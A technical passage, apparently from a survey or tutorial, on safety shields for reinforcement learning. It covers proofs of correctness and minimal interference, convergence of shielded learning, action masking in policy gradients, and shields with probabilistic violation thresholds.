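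Shields for continuous actions often find a replacement action by solving an optimisation problem, and Krasowski and colleagues report that small numerical errors sometimes left their shield without a solution. One way to prepare for this is to have the optimiser plan a sequence of actions that ends in a region where a known controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. The robot carries out the first action and stores the rest. If the optimiser fails at the next step, the robot follows the stored plan until the optimiser finds a solution again or the robot reaches the safe region.

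## What is guaranteed about behaviour: correctness and minimal interference

Every shield built from the winning region W is correct and minimally interfering, whether it sits before or after the agent. Correct means that the shielded agent never breaks the rule. Minimally interfering means that the shield blocks an action only when no shield could guarantee the rule after allowing it. Alshiekh and colleagues prove both properties for pre-shields and note that the reasoning for post-shields is similar.

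### Why a shielded agent never breaks the rule

A run produces a trace s₀a₀s₁a₁… of states and actions. The observer function f labels the states, and the safety automaton reads the pairs (f(s₀), a₀), (f(s₁), a₁) and so on. A shield is correct if two conditions hold:

- Every trace that the agent, the shield and the environment can jointly produce satisfies the rule.
- The shield allows at least one action at every step.

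Without the second condition, a shield could keep the rule by blocking everything, and the run would simply stop.

The proof is by induction. Let gₜ = (qₜ, mₜ) be the state of the safety game at step t, where qₜ is the state of the rule's automaton and mₜ is the state of the model's automaton.

1. The initial state g₀ is in W.
2. Suppose gₜ is in W. By the construction of W, at least one action then leads to another state in W, whatever label arrives. The shield lets only such actions reach the environment, so gₜ₊₁ is in W too.
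3. By induction, the game never leaves W, and the shield never runs out of actions.
4. W contains only safe states. So at every step, either qₜ is not the rule's error state or mₜ is the model's error state.
5. The real environment never drives the model's automaton into its error state, because that is what it means for the model to be an abstraction. So qₜ is never the rule's error state, and the trace satisfies the rule.

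The proof does not depend on how the agent chooses its actions, so it covers an untrained agent, one that acts at random, and one that is trying to crash. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) makes this explicit by treating a shield as a function from policies to policies. A correct shield, in this formulation, turns every policy into a safe one, including policies that randomise or depend on the whole history. The guarantee therefore holds from the first training step, and no later update to the agent can invalidate it.

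### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes that the system starts in a winning state. The synthesis program checks this for the model's initial state, but the real system also has to be in a matching state when the shield is switched on. If a car is heading for a cliff 30 metres away at 20 metres per second, a shield switched on at that point can't stop it from going over. Simulators often start each episode from a random position, in which case every possible starting position has to be winning.

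Step 5 fails if the environment does something outside the model, such as letting more water into the tank than the assumed maximum.

The labels must be both correct and current. Suppose the tank's gauge is one second late and the valve has been closed for a while. The true label has just fallen from 2 to 1, so the agent must open the valve now. The shield still receives 2 and lets the valve stay closed, and a second later the label may be 0, which breaks the rule.

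Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, compute shields that allow for a known maximum delay. Such a shield has only an old state and the actions sent since then, so it must choose actions that are safe in every state the environment could now be in. They tested this in the driving simulator CARLA. In their model, a pedestrian can move 1 metre in each half-second step, so with a delay of three steps the pedestrian may be 3 metres from the last observed position, and the shield brakes earlier. Computing it took 119 seconds, compared with 0.8 seconds for a shield without delay.

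The second condition of correctness also failed in the same tests. The model rounded the car's position and speed to whole numbers, and the rounding errors occasionally took the game into a state with no allowed action. None of the runs broke the safety rule, but the proof no longer guarantees that result.

A neural network that reads camera images will sometimes report the wrong state. The shield of Carr and colleagues considers every state that could have produced the reading. This is sound, but if the network can occasionally mistake almost any state for another, hardly any action is safe in all of them. The shield in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) instead tracks how likely each state is, given the readings so far. For each action, it adds up the probabilities of the states in which a shield with perfect perception would allow that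 action and compares the total with a threshold.

The network's error rates are estimated from a limited set of labelled images, so they are known only as ranges, and the shield uses the lowest total that fits them. If the total for "steer left" could be between 0.93 and 0.98 and the threshold is 0.95, the shield blocks the action. This guarantee is weaker than the theorem above. It gives a lower bound on the probability of staying safe for a limited number of steps, and it holds only if the true error rates lie within the estimated ranges.

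Step 2 also assumes that the environment receives the action the shield sent. If the valve jams open when the shield sends a command to close it, the shield records it as closed while the tank keeps filling. The designer can include jams in the model by letting the environment determine whether a command takes effect. But if every command may fail, the environment can always make the tank overflow, so no shield exists. The model therefore has to limit the failures, for example to one failed command at a time, and the guarantee holds only if the real valve stays within that limit.

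The theorem covers only the formula as written, which may differ from what the designer meant. The tank's valve is supposed to hold each new setting for three seconds, but the formula covers only changes after the first step. If the valve was closed before the run and the agent opens it at step 0, the shield lets the agent close it again at step 1. In the pedestrian tests of Cano Córdoba and colleagues, a state was unsafe only if the car was moving faster than 2 metres per second near a pedestrian, so a car that hit someone at exactly that speed would not have broken the rule.

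### Why correctness is not enough

A shield can be correct but still useless. Bloem and colleagues warn against a traffic-light shield that ignores the controller and keeps both lights red. This shield satisfies all three of their rules, but it prevents anyone from crossing the junction.

Cano Córdoba (2025), in the thesis *Towards Responsible AI*, gives a general way to build such shields, which is to replace the agent's actions with those of any controller that obeys the rule. For the tank, the controller could open the valve when the level falls to 10 litres and close it when the level reaches 90. The tank would never overflow or run dry, but the agent could not learn to save energy, because its choices would have no effect. At the opposite extreme, a shield that lets every action through never interferes, but it isn't correct for most rules.

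Minimal interference rules out shields that block actions unnecessarily. Alshiekh and colleagues consider all shields that enforce the rule in every MDP that fits the abstraction. A shield is minimally interfering if it blocks an action only when all of these shields would have to block it. Heck and colleagues state the property in terms of policies, requiring the shield to leave a policy unchanged if it already obeys the rule.

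Under a 2017 definition of minimal interference, a shield must not interfere with any run that turns out to be safe. Cano Córdoba shows that defining the property in terms of single runs is a mistake. Suppose the agent closes the tank's valve at label 3 and nobody happens to use any water for the next few seconds. The run obeys the rule, so the 2017 definition would require the shield to permit it, but the shield has to decide before anyone knows whether water will be used.

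### Why the shield had to block the action

Suppose the shield blocks action a after some history. To prove minimal interference, Alshiekh and colleagues construct an environment in which a really is dangerous.

1. Build a new MDP from the abstraction. Its states are pairs of a state of the model's automaton and a label. After each action, it picks the next label at random, with equal probability, from all the labels that the model permits.
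2. This MDP fits the abstraction. It could also have produced the history so far, because every finite sequence of labels that the model permits has a positive probability in it.
3. The shield blocked a because it leads out of W. From there, the environment in the game can force a violation within some number of steps n, using only labels that the model permits.
4. In the new MDP, each of the labels needed has a probability of at least 1/|L|, where |L| is the number of labels. So whatever the agent does after a, the probability of a violation is at least (1/|L|)ⁿ, which is small but not zero.

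The information available to the shield does not rule out this MDP, so a shield that allowed a could not guarantee the rule in every environment that fits the abstraction.

In the tank example, the shield blocks the agent from closing the valve at label 3. With the valve closed, the label in the model can either fall by one or stay the same, so the new MDP gives each outcome a probability of 1/2. The probability of three falls in a row, which would break the rule before the agent may open the valve again, is 1/8.

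The proof depends on the rule being a safety property, because any violation of a safety property happens within finitely many steps. Every finite sequence of permitted labels has a positive probability in the constructed MDP, but an infinite sequence can have probability zero.

### Minimal relative to the model

The proof of minimal interference needs only one environment in which the blocked action is dangerous, and that environment may be nothing like the real one. If nobody in the building uses hot water between midnight and five, closing the valve at label 3 is safe at two in the morning, but the shield still blocks it because its model has no clock. A model with a clock and a rule about night-time use would give a less restrictive shield. That shield would also be minimally interfering relative to the new model, but its guarantee would fail if someone used hot water during those hours.

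In the CARLA driving tests, the designers deliberately overestimated how fast cars could accelerate and underestimated how well they could brake. At a crossing without traffic lights, the shield was also built to handle the worst the other car could do. The worst often didn't happen, so the shield switched on and off several times in a single run, especially when it had to allow for longer delays.

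Because the model contains no probabilities, the guarantee also does not depend on how likely the danger is. Suppose the label in the real tank has a 1/1,000 chance of falling each second, independently of what happened before. The probability of three falls in a row is then one in a billion, but the shield blocks closing the valve at label 3 just as it would if that probability were 1/8. Heck and colleagues warn that such a shield may block most of an agent's actions, even though it is minimally interfering.

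The designer could leave three falls in a row out of the model. The shield would then allow the action, but its guarantee would not cover that case. If the agent closed the valve at label 3 a million times, the chance of at least one violation would be about 0.1%. That may well be acceptable, but the risk would still be zero according to the proof. Stating the accepted risk as a threshold is more honest, although Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can then keep both guarantees in full for every MDP.

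### What minimal interference means for a post-shield

Minimal interference determines which actions a shield blocks, and this fully specifies a pre-shield. Cano Córdoba proves that a safety game with a winning strategy has exactly one minimally interfering pre-shield. Such a game has many minimally interfering post-shields, which all block the same actions but may replace them differently.

The choice of replacement affects how often the shield intervenes later. Suppose the farm road is green and the controller selects green for both roads. The shield can leave only the farm road green, which changes one of the two selected lights, or turn both lights red, which changes two. If the controller next selects green for the highway alone, a shield that left the farm road green has to intervene again, because green may not pass directly from one road to the other. A shield that turned both lights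 red can let the selection through. Both shields are minimally interfering, but the first intervenes twice and the second once.

Bloem and colleagues' original definition of minimum interference also required the shield's output to stay as close as possible to the design's. Once the design has made a violation unavoidable for some future inputs, their shield may deviate from it for at most k steps in a row. If the design makes another error during those steps, the shield stops limiting its deviation and enforces only the rules. *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* (2019) repeats the criticism that such shields handle bursts of errors poorly. Its shield instead chooses outputs that minimise the deviation over a planning horizon.

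Cano Córdoba and colleagues try to reduce later interventions by choosing the replacement action that leads to the best state. They rate a state by either the number of steps to the nearest unsafe state or the longest observation delay at which the agent could still stay safe. Both measures led to almost the same rate of intervention, and the number of steps takes much less computation. Neither measure reflects the agent's task, so a replacement action that keeps a drone far from every building may also keep it far from its destination.

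## What is guaranteed about learning: convergence to an optimal policy

A shield can be correct and minimally interfering even if the agent never learns anything useful. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore address learning separately. They argue that the environment and the shield together form a new MDP, so any learning algorithm that converges on MDPs also converges with a shield. This argument depends on conditions that are easy to break.

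### The product of environment and shield

The new MDP is the product MDP. Its states are pairs (s, g), where s is the state of the environment and g is the state of the shield. The two placements give different products:

| | Pre-shield | Post-shield |
|---|---|---|
| Actions available in (s, g) | allowed(g, f(s)) | all actions |
| Action executed if the agent picks a | a | c, which is a if a is allowed and its replacement a′ if not |
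| Next state of the shield | g′ = δ(g, f(s), a) | g′ = δ(g, f(s), c) |
| Probability of moving to (s′, g′) | P(s, a, s′) | P(s, c, s′) |
| Reward | R(s, a, s′) | R(s, c, s′) |

A pre-shield removes unsafe actions, and a post-shield replaces them with safe ones. When the tank's label is 95 and the valve is closed and free to change, "close" is the only action available in the pre-shield's product. Both "open" and "close" are available in the post-shield's product, but they have the same transition probabilities and reward because the shield replaces "open" with "close". In each product, the next pair depends only on the current pair and the chosen action, so each is an MDP.

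Textbooks usually define an MDP with the same actions in every state. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, note that the classical theory can handle actions that vary with the state, though the notation is clumsier. They write that if the learner knows which actions are valid, the learning problem is statistically no different from ordinary reinforcement learning. It becomes harder if the learner has to discover the valid actions by trying them. In one of their examples, only one of many first actions is valid and any other ends the episode with no reward, so every algorithm has to guess. With a shield, the agent doesn't have to guess, because the designer has computed the valid actions in advance.

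The two products also have the same optimal values. Proposing a forbidden action to a post-shield has the same effect as proposing its replacement, so it adds no new option. In both cases, the best achievable return V from the pair (s, g) satisfies

V(s, g) = max over a in allowed(g, f(s)) of Σ P(s, a, s′) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′, g′)]

where the sum runs over all next states s′.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this result that also covers continuous states and actions. Its safety filter is a function that takes the current state and the proposed action and returns the action to execute. The paper treats the filter as part of the environment, like the post-shield in the table. Any convergence proof for ordinary MDPs then still applies, with the redirected transitions and rewards in place of the original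 ones. The paper assumes that rewards are bounded, training starts in a safe state, and the environment, rewards and filter never change.

### Why the learner must see the shield's state

The argument treats the pair (s, g) as the learner's state, so the learner has to observe g as well as s. One of the rules in Alshiekh and colleagues' 9 × 9 grid world shows why. The robot must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps, so the shield has to count the steps it has spent there. Suppose the robot can wait as well as move, and a post-shield replaces a forbidden "wait" with a move north, off the bomb:

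| The robot's cell | Shield's count | Allowed actions | Effect of proposing "wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | 1 | wait, north, east, south, west | The robot stays on the bomb |
| Bomb | 2 | north, east, south, west | The robot moves north |

A learner that sees only the cell can't tell these two situations apart. It finds that "wait" sometimes keeps it on the bomb and sometimes moves it north. Outcomes in an MDP can be random, but their probabilities must be fixed, and here they depend on the robot's policy. If the robot proposes "wait" with probability q at each step on the bomb, an average visit contains q proposals to wait at count 1 and q² at count 2. The fraction that succeeds is q/(q + q²), or 1/(1 + q). This is 91% for a robot that seldom waits (q = 0.1) and 50% for one that always does. The environment seems to change as the robot learns, so a convergence proof for MDPs doesn't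 apply.

*A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) states the general requirement that whenever the learner represents two histories by the same state, every action must have the same probabilities of next states and rewards after both. The two situations on the bomb violate this requirement for "wait" unless the learner's state includes the count.

A pre-shield's list of allowed actions supplies some of the missing information. In this example the list is enough, because it contains "wait" at count 1 but not at count 2. If the rule allowed three steps on the bomb, the lists at counts 1 and 2 would be identical, even though the robot could wait twice more at count 1 and only once more at count 2.

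Adding the shield's state creates few extra states here, since each bomb cell only splits into two. Larger shields can add far more. In the earlier example of ten independent deadlines, a table of Q-values might need separate entries for each of about 60 million combinations of automaton states.

The learner can do without g if s already determines it. Alshiekh and colleagues describe one such case, in which the rule is an invariant, so its automaton has only one state besides the error state, and the latest label is enough to determine the state of the model. An example is a drone that must never hit a building, if its model tracks only its position. The shield then needs no memory, and the product has the same states as the environment. With the tank's valve rule, s does not determine g, because how long ago the valve last moved can't be determined from the water level and the valve's setting.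 The designer could add a timer to the agent's observations, but that would give the agent part of the shield's state.

### Agents that are unaware of the shield

Alshiekh and colleagues assume for both shield placements that the learner takes the shield's state as input, and their convergence argument relies on this assumption. This is in tension with their statement that, behind a post-shield, the learning algorithm sees only the environment's state and the agent "does not even need to know that it is shielded".

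This remark applies to agents that have finished training and follow a fixed policy. An agent that is still learning without seeing the shield's state is just as safe, but the convergence argument applies to it only if the environment's state determines the shield's state.

An agent can satisfy the condition without knowing about the shield. For example, it could observe the bomb counter as one more number, without knowing where it comes from. Oh and colleagues' agent doesn't know about its filter either, but their theorem still applies because the filter has no memory and its output depends only on the current state and the proposed action.

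### Keeping the shield fixed

The product has fixed transition probabilities only if the shield is fixed. Alshiekh and colleagues allow a post-shield to choose replacements at random, with probabilities that depend on the environment's state, the shield's state and the agent's ranked proposals, as long as these probabilities do not change over time. Könighofer and colleagues state the same condition for the restrictions that a pre-shield imposes.

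Some useful shields break this condition. The repair system of Georgescu and colleagues rewrites the rule during a run. Könighofer and colleagues describe shields that relax their limit on risk as the agent improves and tighten it if the agent starts to approach unsafe regions. If such changes eventually stop, Q-learning can still converge, since it does so from any starting values. If they never stop, the agent may never settle on a policy.

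A post-shield that picks the safe action with the highest Q-value also changes over time, because the Q-values change during learning. The agent can still converge if it updates Q-values only for executed actions, not for proposals the shield replaced, and considers only allowed actions when it computes the best value in the next state. Its data are then samples from the pre-shield's product, where the effect of an action doesn't depend on whether the agent or the shield selected it. The set of allowed actions must stay fixed and the agent must keep trying all of them, but the shield's choice of replacement can change.

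### Which algorithms converge

The product argument can't make an algorithm converge if it doesn't already do so on ordinary MDPs. Q-learning with a table does, under standard conditions. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, wrote a proof of this in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Zhang argues that such checking is worthwhile because some published convergence proofs in reinforcement learning have turned out to be wrong. The theorem has these conditions:

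- The MDP has finitely many states and actions, and the discount factor is below 1.
- The agent chooses its actions during learning by a fixed policy, which can be a poor one.
- From any pair of a state and an action, this policy can eventually lead to any other pair, and the pairs don't recur in a strict cycle.
- The learning rate at step t is 1/(t + 2)^ν, with ν between 2/3 and 1. For ν = 0.8, the rate starts at 0.57 and falls to 0.004 after 1,000 steps.

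The Q-values then converge with probability 1 to those of an optimal policy. In practice, agents usually choose actions using their current Q-values, so their policy changes as they learn. Older pen-and-paper proofs cover this case if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and uses a suitable learning rate for each state-action pair. Zhang expects a computer-checked proof for changing policies to require major additions.

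All these conditions have to hold in the product, as Oh and colleagues point out for their filtered environment. A shield can break the third condition. Suppose a robot can roll down a ramp from room A to room B, and the only way back is a staircase that the shield blocks. Once the robot rolls down, it can't return to room A and stops learning about it. Restarting some episodes in room A would solve this.

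Reinforcement learning with neural networks generally has no guarantee of converging to an optimal policy. Q-learning with function approximation can diverge even on very small MDPs, with or without a shield. Könighofer and colleagues used PPO with neural networks for their drones, and Alshiekh and colleagues used deep Q-learning for their simulated car, so the convergence theorem for tabular learning doesn't cover either experiment.

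### Masked actions in policy-gradient methods

PPO is a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the parameters θ of a policy π in the direction that increases the expected return J. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) writes the direction as

∇J = E[Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) Gₜ]

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ, E is the average over runs of the policy, and Gₜ is the return that follows action aₜ. The network gives each action a score, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. When the program masks an action and rescales the other probabilities, it must also compute the gradient from the rescaled ones.

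In the earlier example of a drone, masking north changed the probabilities of north, east and south from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0, 0.6 and 0.4. If the drone then flies east, the gradient of log π with respect to each score is:

| Score | Using masked probabilities | Using the original probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| North | 0 | −0.5 |
| East | +0.4 | +0.7 |
| South | −0.4 | −0.2 |

With the original probabilities, every good result from flying east would lower the score for north, even though the drone was never allowed to fly north. With the masked probabilities, the score for north stays the same. Huang and Ontañón proved in 2020 that this kind of masking keeps the policy gradient correct, meaning that each update points in the right direction on average. This doesn't guarantee that a neural network reaches the best policy.

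Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, explain how training without a mask can make an agent less likely to choose an action where it needs it. In their example, an agent walks along a corridor to a staircase, where it has to choose "descend". This action is useless in the corridor, so training lowers its score there. Because the network uses the same parameters for every state, the score also falls at the staircase before the agent has reached it.

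They prove a bound for policies whose scores are linear functions of a set of features. If there are n actions, all equally likely at first, then after T updates the probability of "descend" at the unvisited staircase is at most

e^(−K)/n

where K is the total suppression over those updates. With five actions and K = 5, this is about 0.0013, so the agent would try "descend" less than once in 700 visits. The proof has two conditions. The invalid action must be strictly worse than some valid action in every visited state, and the features of the staircase must overlap with those of the visited states, weighted by how strongly the updates there push the action down. In their neural networks, the correlation between such features was between 0.4 and 0.8. A common remedy, which rewards the policy for staying random, can keep the probability above zero but doesn't remove the suppression.

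The result matters for post-shields because Zabounidis and colleagues count unsafe actions as invalid. A penalty for each blocked proposal can make proposing an unsafe action strictly worse than proposing a safe one. This also happens without a penalty if the shield's replacement is worse than the best safe action. For example, a drone that hovers whenever the shield blocks "north" may learn to avoid flying north even where north is safe and leads to its destination.

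Masking prevents this suppression, but then the network isn't trained to recognize valid actions. Zabounidis and colleagues found that policies trained with masks failed without them. They therefore trained the network to predict validity as well, and using its predictions as masks reduced performance by only about 2%. Predicted masks can help when exact masks aren't available after training, but they can be wrong, so they can't replace a shield's guarantee.

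### Replaced actions in policy-gradient methods

For some algorithms, it makes no difference whether the learner treats a post-shield as part of the environment or as part of its own policy. Markgraf and colleagues prove this for algorithms with stochastic policies, such as A2C, that learn the values of states rather than actions. If both versions start from the same parameters, they make identical updates and end with the same policy. The analysis doesn't cover PPO or soft actor-critic, which modify the basic policy gradient.

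With a deterministic policy, the two versions learn differently, and action aliasing can stop both from improving. Suppose a robot has two motors, each with a safe speed of at most 1, and the policy proposes 1.5 for both. The shield executes the nearest safe speeds, 1 and 1. The gradient is zero for both motors, even if the best speed for each is 0.5. If only one motor were above its limit, the learner could still improve the speed of the other. Markgraf and colleagues note that errors in the learned values can help when the shield is part of the environment, because an imperfect estimate may have a slope where the true values are flat.

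The usual remedy, a penalty for corrections, doesn't in principle lower the achievable return, because a policy that proposes only safe actions never incurs it. But the penalty can lower the return of a policy that adds random noise to its actions. If the best speed is exactly at the limit of 1, some of the policy's proposals will exceed the limit, so the penalty pushes its average speed below 1.

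### What "optimal" means under a shield

An optimal policy in the product MDP is the best policy the shield permits. It may be much worse than the best policy that is actually safe.

Suppose a warehouse robot earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the loading bay and nothing before that, with a discount factor of 0.9. It can take a 4-step route through a narrow passage or a 10-step route around the shelves, and both are safe. But the shield's model divides the floor into large cells, and the passage shares a cell with part of a shelf. In the model, entering that cell could mean hitting the shelf, so the shield blocks the passage.

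| Route | Permitted by the shield? | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Through the passage, 4 steps | no | 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656 |
| Around the shelves, 10 steps | yes | 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349 |

A learner that converges under this shield takes the longer route and gets 47% less return than it could have. More training can't help, because the agent never gets to try the passage and so can't discover the loss. To fix this, the designer has to divide the cell into smaller ones. The size of the loss depends on the task. With a discount factor of 0.99, the shorter and longer routes would have values of 0.961 and 0.904, a difference of only 6%.

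Oh and colleagues prove a stronger result for a "perfect filter", which blocks an action only if it could take the agent out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever. The best policy under a perfect filter earns as much as the best policy that is certain to be safe. If a policy's value is within ε of the optimum in the filtered environment, then running it with the filter gives a value within ε of the best safe policy's. They conclude that enforcing safety need not reduce the performance an agent eventually reaches.

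The warehouse shield isn't perfect in this sense, although it may be minimally interfering relative to its model. A perfect filter requires exact knowledge of what can happen in the real environment, and it is also difficult to compute. Oh and colleagues write that the standard exact method doesn't scale beyond six continuous state dimensions. Their robots had 40 and 72 observation dimensions, so they approximated the filter with neural networks, and the optimality theorem doesn't strictly apply to the result.

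If the passage had a one-in-a-million chance of an unavoidable collision, even a perfect filter would block it, and the robot would still have to take the 10-step route.

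## Allowing a small probability of violation

A shield with an absolute guarantee has to block a warehouse passage even if the chance of a collision there is one in a million. A designer who finds this too strict can set a violation threshold, the highest acceptable probability of breaking the rule. A policy then counts as safe if its probability of breaking the rule, measured from the start of a run, is no higher than the threshold. Enforcing a threshold is harder than enforcing an absolute rule because small risks add up over the steps of a run and across the different ways a run can go.

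### When every command can fail

Suppose a drone flies past a building in either a near lane or a far lane. At each step there is a 1% chance that its motors fail to respond and the wind pushes it from the far lane into the near lane, or from the near lane into the wall. In the safety game, the environment can make the motors fail twice in a row, so every position in the air is a losing one. No shield exists if the drone starts in the air. If it starts on a landing pad where it can stay forever, the shield only allows it to stay there. More reliable motors would not help, because the game does not use probabilities.

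Heck and colleagues measured a similar effect in a 5 × 3 grid with slippery cells and a pit. Without a shield, an agent that pursued only reward fell into the pit with probability 12.5%. A shield that allowed no avoidable risk prevented this but let through only 2% of the agent's choices.

### The lowest risk that any policy can achieve

To apply a threshold, a shield needs to know how dangerous each state is. The usual measure is the minimal violation probability, the lowest probability of breaking the rule that any policy can achieve from that state. Let s be a pair of an environment state and a state of the rule's safety automaton, so that breaking the rule means reaching an error state. The minimal violation probability within h steps is then

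- m(s, h) = 1 if s is an error state
- m(s, 0) = 0 for every other state
- m(s, h) = min over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) × m(s′, h − 1) in all remaining cases

This is a probabilistic version of the backward algorithm for safety games. The agent still picks the safest action, but the environment follows known probabilities instead of being treated as an adversary. Könighofer and colleagues note that the computation takes time linear in the number of states, actions and steps.

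In the far lane, the drone's safest action is to fly straight ahead. In the near lane, it is to move away from the building:

| Steps left | Near lane | Far lane |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |

The entry for the far lane with two steps left is 0.01 × 0.01, the probability of two failures in a row.

The probability of a violation grows with the number of steps. If the drone takes one step per second and always chooses the safest action, it still has about a 95% chance of crashing within 30,000 steps, or a little over eight hours. Without a time limit the probability is 1, so no policy could meet a lower threshold. Könighofer and colleagues therefore usually count only violations within a finite horizon, such as the length of the mission, the battery life or the duration of an emergency procedure. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning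 via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) add that errors in an estimated model accumulate over longer horizons. But in their Pac-Man tests, a shield that looked ten steps ahead could not keep three or four ghosts from encircling the player.

### Comparing an action with the safest one

The shield of Jansen and colleagues judges each action relative to the alternatives. Let r(a) be the minimal violation probability after action a, and let r* be the lowest of these values in the current state. The shield allows a if

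δ × r(a) ≤ r*

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. If three actions carry risks of 2%, 3% and 10% and δ is 0.5, the shield allows the first two and blocks the 10% action, because half of 10% is more than 2%. With δ = 1 it allows only the safest action, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing.

This shield always allows at least one action, even in states where every action is dangerous, because the safest one always passes. The shield is also easy to adjust during a run. Jansen and colleagues lower δ when the agent stops making progress and restore it once progress resumes.

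However, δ does not set a threshold on the probability of violation, so the shield can be too strict or too lenient. Suppose the designer accepts a risk of up to 10%, δ is 0.5, and the agent makes only one choice. If its options carry risks of 0 and 10%, every policy is safe, but the shield blocks the 10% option. If they carry risks of 10% and 20%, the shield allows the 20% option. Heck and colleagues prove that both errors are possible for every δ and every threshold strictly between 0 and 1.

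In practice, a relative threshold often makes the shield too strict. Whenever a zero-risk action exists, a shield with any positive δ blocks every action with a positive risk, however small. In all four of Heck and colleagues' test environments, this shield behaved exactly like an absolute one. An additive version avoids this problem by allowing any action whose risk exceeds the lowest one by no more than a fixed amount. Neither version limits the total risk of a run, though. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can still violate the rule with high probability.

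### A fixed threshold at every step

In their 2025 review, Könighofer and colleagues use a fixed threshold ε instead. Their shield allows an action if, after it, the minimal probability of a violation within the next h steps is at most ε, as in Tempest's example specification.

They illustrate its weakness with a run of four steps. At each step the agent can choose A, which is harmless, or B, which breaks the rule with probability 0.1. The threshold is also 0.1, so a policy that uses B at most once is safe. The shield evaluates B on the assumption that the agent will choose A from then on, and gets the same answer every time:

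| Step | Risk of B according to the shield | Allowed? | Total risk if the agent has always chosen B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | yes | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | yes | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.1 | yes | 0.271 |
| 4 | 0.1 | yes | 0.344 |

The total is 1 − 0.9⁴, more than three times the threshold. With 44 steps it would be 99%.

Könighofer and colleagues know this and prefer their shield to two alternatives. The first allows B at step 2 only if the agent did not use it at step 1. They object that such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and that they restrict an agent because of risks it has already survived. The second forbids B altogether, which works in this example but in other models can block every action even though safe policies exist. Jansen and colleagues see the same problem with a stricter shield based on the worst possible decisions after each action. At step 1 of the example,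 it would block even A, because three uses of B could follow and bring the risk to 0.271.

A drone that has just survived a dangerous manoeuvre is no more likely to crash at the next step than one that never tried it. A fixed threshold at every step is therefore a reasonable way to limit future risk, and in the review's drone experiment lower thresholds led to fewer crashes. But a designer who accepts a 10% risk for the whole flight needs a shield that tracks how much risk the agent has already taken.

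### Why no shield can keep both guarantees

An absolute shield makes every policy safe and leaves every policy that is already safe unchanged. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield, even one with memory, can do both when the allowed probability of violation is strictly between 0 and 1.

In their example, the agent first enters a left or a right branch at random, with probability 0.5 each. In either branch, it chooses once between a safe action and a risky action that is certain to break the rule. The threshold is 0.5.

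| Choice in the left branch | Choice in the right branch | Probability of a violation | Safe policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 0 | yes |
| risky | safe | 0.5 | yes |
| safe | risky | 0.5 | yes |
| risky | risky | 1 | no |

A shield bases its decision on the run so far and the agent's current choice. It has no information about what the agent would have done in the other branch. Suppose some shield offers both guarantees:

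1. The policy "risky on the left, safe on the right" is safe, so the shield has to leave it untouched. It must therefore let the risky action through in the left branch.
2. The policy "safe on the left, risky on the right" is also safe, so the shield must let the risky action through in the right branch.
3. Now take an agent that chooses the risky action in both branches. In each branch, its run and its choice look exactly like those of one of the two safe policies, so the shield lets the risky action through.
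4. This agent breaks the rule with probability 1, which contradicts the guarantee that every policy becomes safe.

The proof extends to other thresholds by adding a random step at the start. For a threshold of 0.01, that step could break the rule with probability 0.005, lead to the two branches with probability 0.01, and otherwise end the run safely. The agent stays within the threshold only if its risk of breaking the rule after reaching the two branches is at most 0.5, as before.

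The conflict disappears at a threshold of 0, because a policy with zero risk must be safe in every branch, so the shield can check each branch separately. With a positive threshold, whether a risk in one branch is acceptable depends on what the agent would do in the others. A program that could inspect the whole policy could calculate the total risk, but would have to repeat the calculation after every learning update.

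### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield cannot observe the agent's behaviour in other branches, so it has to make an assumption about that behaviour. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes the safest possible behaviour in those branches, and a pessimistic shield, which assumes the most dangerous.

The optimistic shield keeps a running total of avoidable risk. Let m(s) be the minimal violation probability in state s without a time limit, and r(s, c) the minimal violation probability after choice c in that state. The total is

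incurred risk = Σ Pr(k) × [r(sₖ, cₖ) − m(sₖ)]

where the sum covers the steps so far, including the current choice, and Pr(k) is the probability that the run would reach step k in the way it did. The shield lets a choice through as long as this total is at most the threshold minus m(s₀).

This works in the four-step example. Choosing B at step 1 adds 0.1, which uses up the whole allowance. Choosing it again at step 2 would add 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the shield blocks it. But in the example with two branches, the risky action adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in whichever branch the agent enters. This is within the threshold, so the shield allows the action in both branches and the rule can fail with probability 1.

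The pessimistic shield starts from the highest violation probability of any policy and adds up how much of that probability the agent has avoided. In the four-step example, the highest probability is 0.344, and the agent must avoid at least 0.244 of it before the shield allows B. Choosing A three times avoids exactly that much, so the agent may use B at the last step. In the two-branch example, the shield blocks the risky action in both branches.

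The optimistic shield leaves every safe policy untouched, but it gives only a weak guarantee, that the agent's choices so far could belong to a safe policy. The pessimistic shield makes every policy safe, but it may block a choice whenever the choices so far could belong to an unsafe one. Heck and colleagues compare the two shields to presuming the agent innocent and presuming it guilty. Both need little computation at run time because they only update the running total.

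### Saturated shields

The pessimistic shield is stricter than necessary in the two-branch example. It could allow the risky action in the left branch without exceeding the threshold, as long as it still blocked the one in the right branch. Heck and colleagues call a shield saturated if it makes every policy safe but could not allow any additional policy without losing that guarantee.

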